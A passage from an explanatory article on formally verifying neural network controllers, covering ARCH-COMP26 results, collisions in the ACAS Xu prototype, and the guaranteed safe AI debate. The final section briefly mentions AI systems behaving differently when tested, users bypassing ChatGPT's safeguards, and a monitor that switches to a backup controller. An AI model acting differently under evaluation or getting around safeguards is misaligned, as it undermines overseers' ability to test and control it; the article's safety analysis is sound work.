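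| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 3.8 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 7.2 |

The first error comes from using the bound y ≤ 3 when the true maximum is 2. The next step must then include states with x1 up to 2, which the system never reaches. The network's true output at those states is as high as 4, so the error grows even before the next relaxation adds more.

Splitting the initial region into smaller parts reduces the error, but each part needs its own calculation. An invariant set avoids the repetition. The square is an invariant set, so once neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2, we don't have to compute any further steps.

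If every state in the invariant set is acceptable, as Yang and colleagues require, the proof guarantees safety at all future times, provided the model of the system is correct. But the verifier has to cover the whole state space instead of a small region around one input. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a relatively small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours.

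### Closed-loop verification in 2026

The annual ARCH competition tests tools on such loops. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network controls a car's acceleration ten times per second while the car in front slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

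Several benchmarks include more than one controller or starting condition, so the totals below exceed 12.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals aren't directly comparable because each tool attempted a different set of problems. CORA's total also includes a pole-balancing problem that it proved only for a smaller set of initial states. immrax models the network as updating its output continuously, while the other tools model it as updating at fixed intervals. This changes the system enough that immrax refuted a pendulum property the other three proved. immrax's other refutation is doubtful because Sasaki and colleagues list the property as refuted in a table but describe it as verified in the text.

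Most of these controllers are small, and none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The difficulty often comes from the loop itself. CORA took 33 seconds to verify that a quadrotor drone reaches a certain height and stays there. CROWN-Reach divided the initial region into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the region to a hundredth of its width in each direction that varies. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably.

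Training a navigation controller on sets of states can make it faster to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained this way.

The verdict can also depend on how people respond to the network. One benchmark uses a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and each pilot may choose from several accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

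### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Reluplex proved property 3 for 42 ACAS Xu networks, so these networks always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proof doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid each other, because turning takes time and the system can change its advice every second.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They count as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

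Bak and Tran didn't compute the networks' output sets. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid before each run of a network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then worked backwards:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells, 1,267,200 in their first attempt.
2. For each cell, compute every state that could have led there one second earlier.
3. Keep only those states where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
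4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or a valid starting state appears.

This usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns the drone back into it. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −π to π. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the collision.

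Random simulation finds such cases much less efficiently. The simulations produced about 17 collisions on average in 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about one in 21 million when their vertical separation was changing. They also missed the collisions at more extreme speeds that the backward search found.

Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The original system, without rounding, can cause a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so the deployed system would have to round its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, because the controller would behave like a large lookup table, usually with only slightly worse performance. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per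 second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could pass through the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks.

The collisions are stronger evidence than the safety proof. They occur even without late reactions or sensor errors, while the proof would need to be extended to cover those problems before anyone could rely on it in flight. Both results concern an early prototype, so neither shows whether a later version of ACAS Xu is safe.

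### Could proofs make advanced AI safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using proofs to control the risks of much more capable AI. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence, especially if an attacker is looking for failures or a system behaves differently when tested. For example, ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must.

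The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. An input-output property needs no world model, but it can't express most of the harms that worry people. For instance, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens to the person who follows it.

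Under the proposal, a verifier can check each output of a huge neural network before the output has any effect, so nobody has to verify the network itself. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the original and to be free of certain security flaws. If a verifier proves that the translation meets the specification, it doesn't matter how the language model works. This avoids the size limits of network verification, but only for outputs whose effects we can model.

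Critics doubt that we can model enough of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee properties of its software, but not that it would land successfully or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly.

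*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be an over-approximation, like those used for neural networks, rather than exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly by requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in a broad set.

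This answers the objection about exactness, but we can prove fewer properties with a broader model. Bak and Tran note that no collision avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit the drone. To prove anything useful, we have to exclude some of the other pilot's possible actions, and the guarantee then depends on whether we were right to exclude them.

A guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Someone must justify the value of ε separately, because it doesn't follow from the proof.

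One response is to repeatedly renew short-term guarantees. The reply to critics describes a system with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier repeatedly proves that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next few steps. A monitor also compares events with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree. This works only if a safe fallback exists and the monitor detects the problem in time. Stopping is not a safe fallback for an aircraft in flight, and once a chatbot has released harmful information, it is too late to take it back.

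Specifying harm may be even harder than modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop matching what we care about once an AI optimises for it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI could help people write and criticise specifications. They also list narrower tasks with clearer requirements, such as making DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. The case for guaranteed safe AI is strongest for such tasks, since for a general-purpose assistant it still depends on a specification that nobody has written.

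The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. The programme changed direction in November 2025 because, as ARIA (2025) explained, several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. The new plan, set out by programme director Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, is to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. These tools could make proofs much easier to produce, but they would not by themselves show that a world model is accurate. One of the plan's research questions is how to expand the types of systems that people can model formally.
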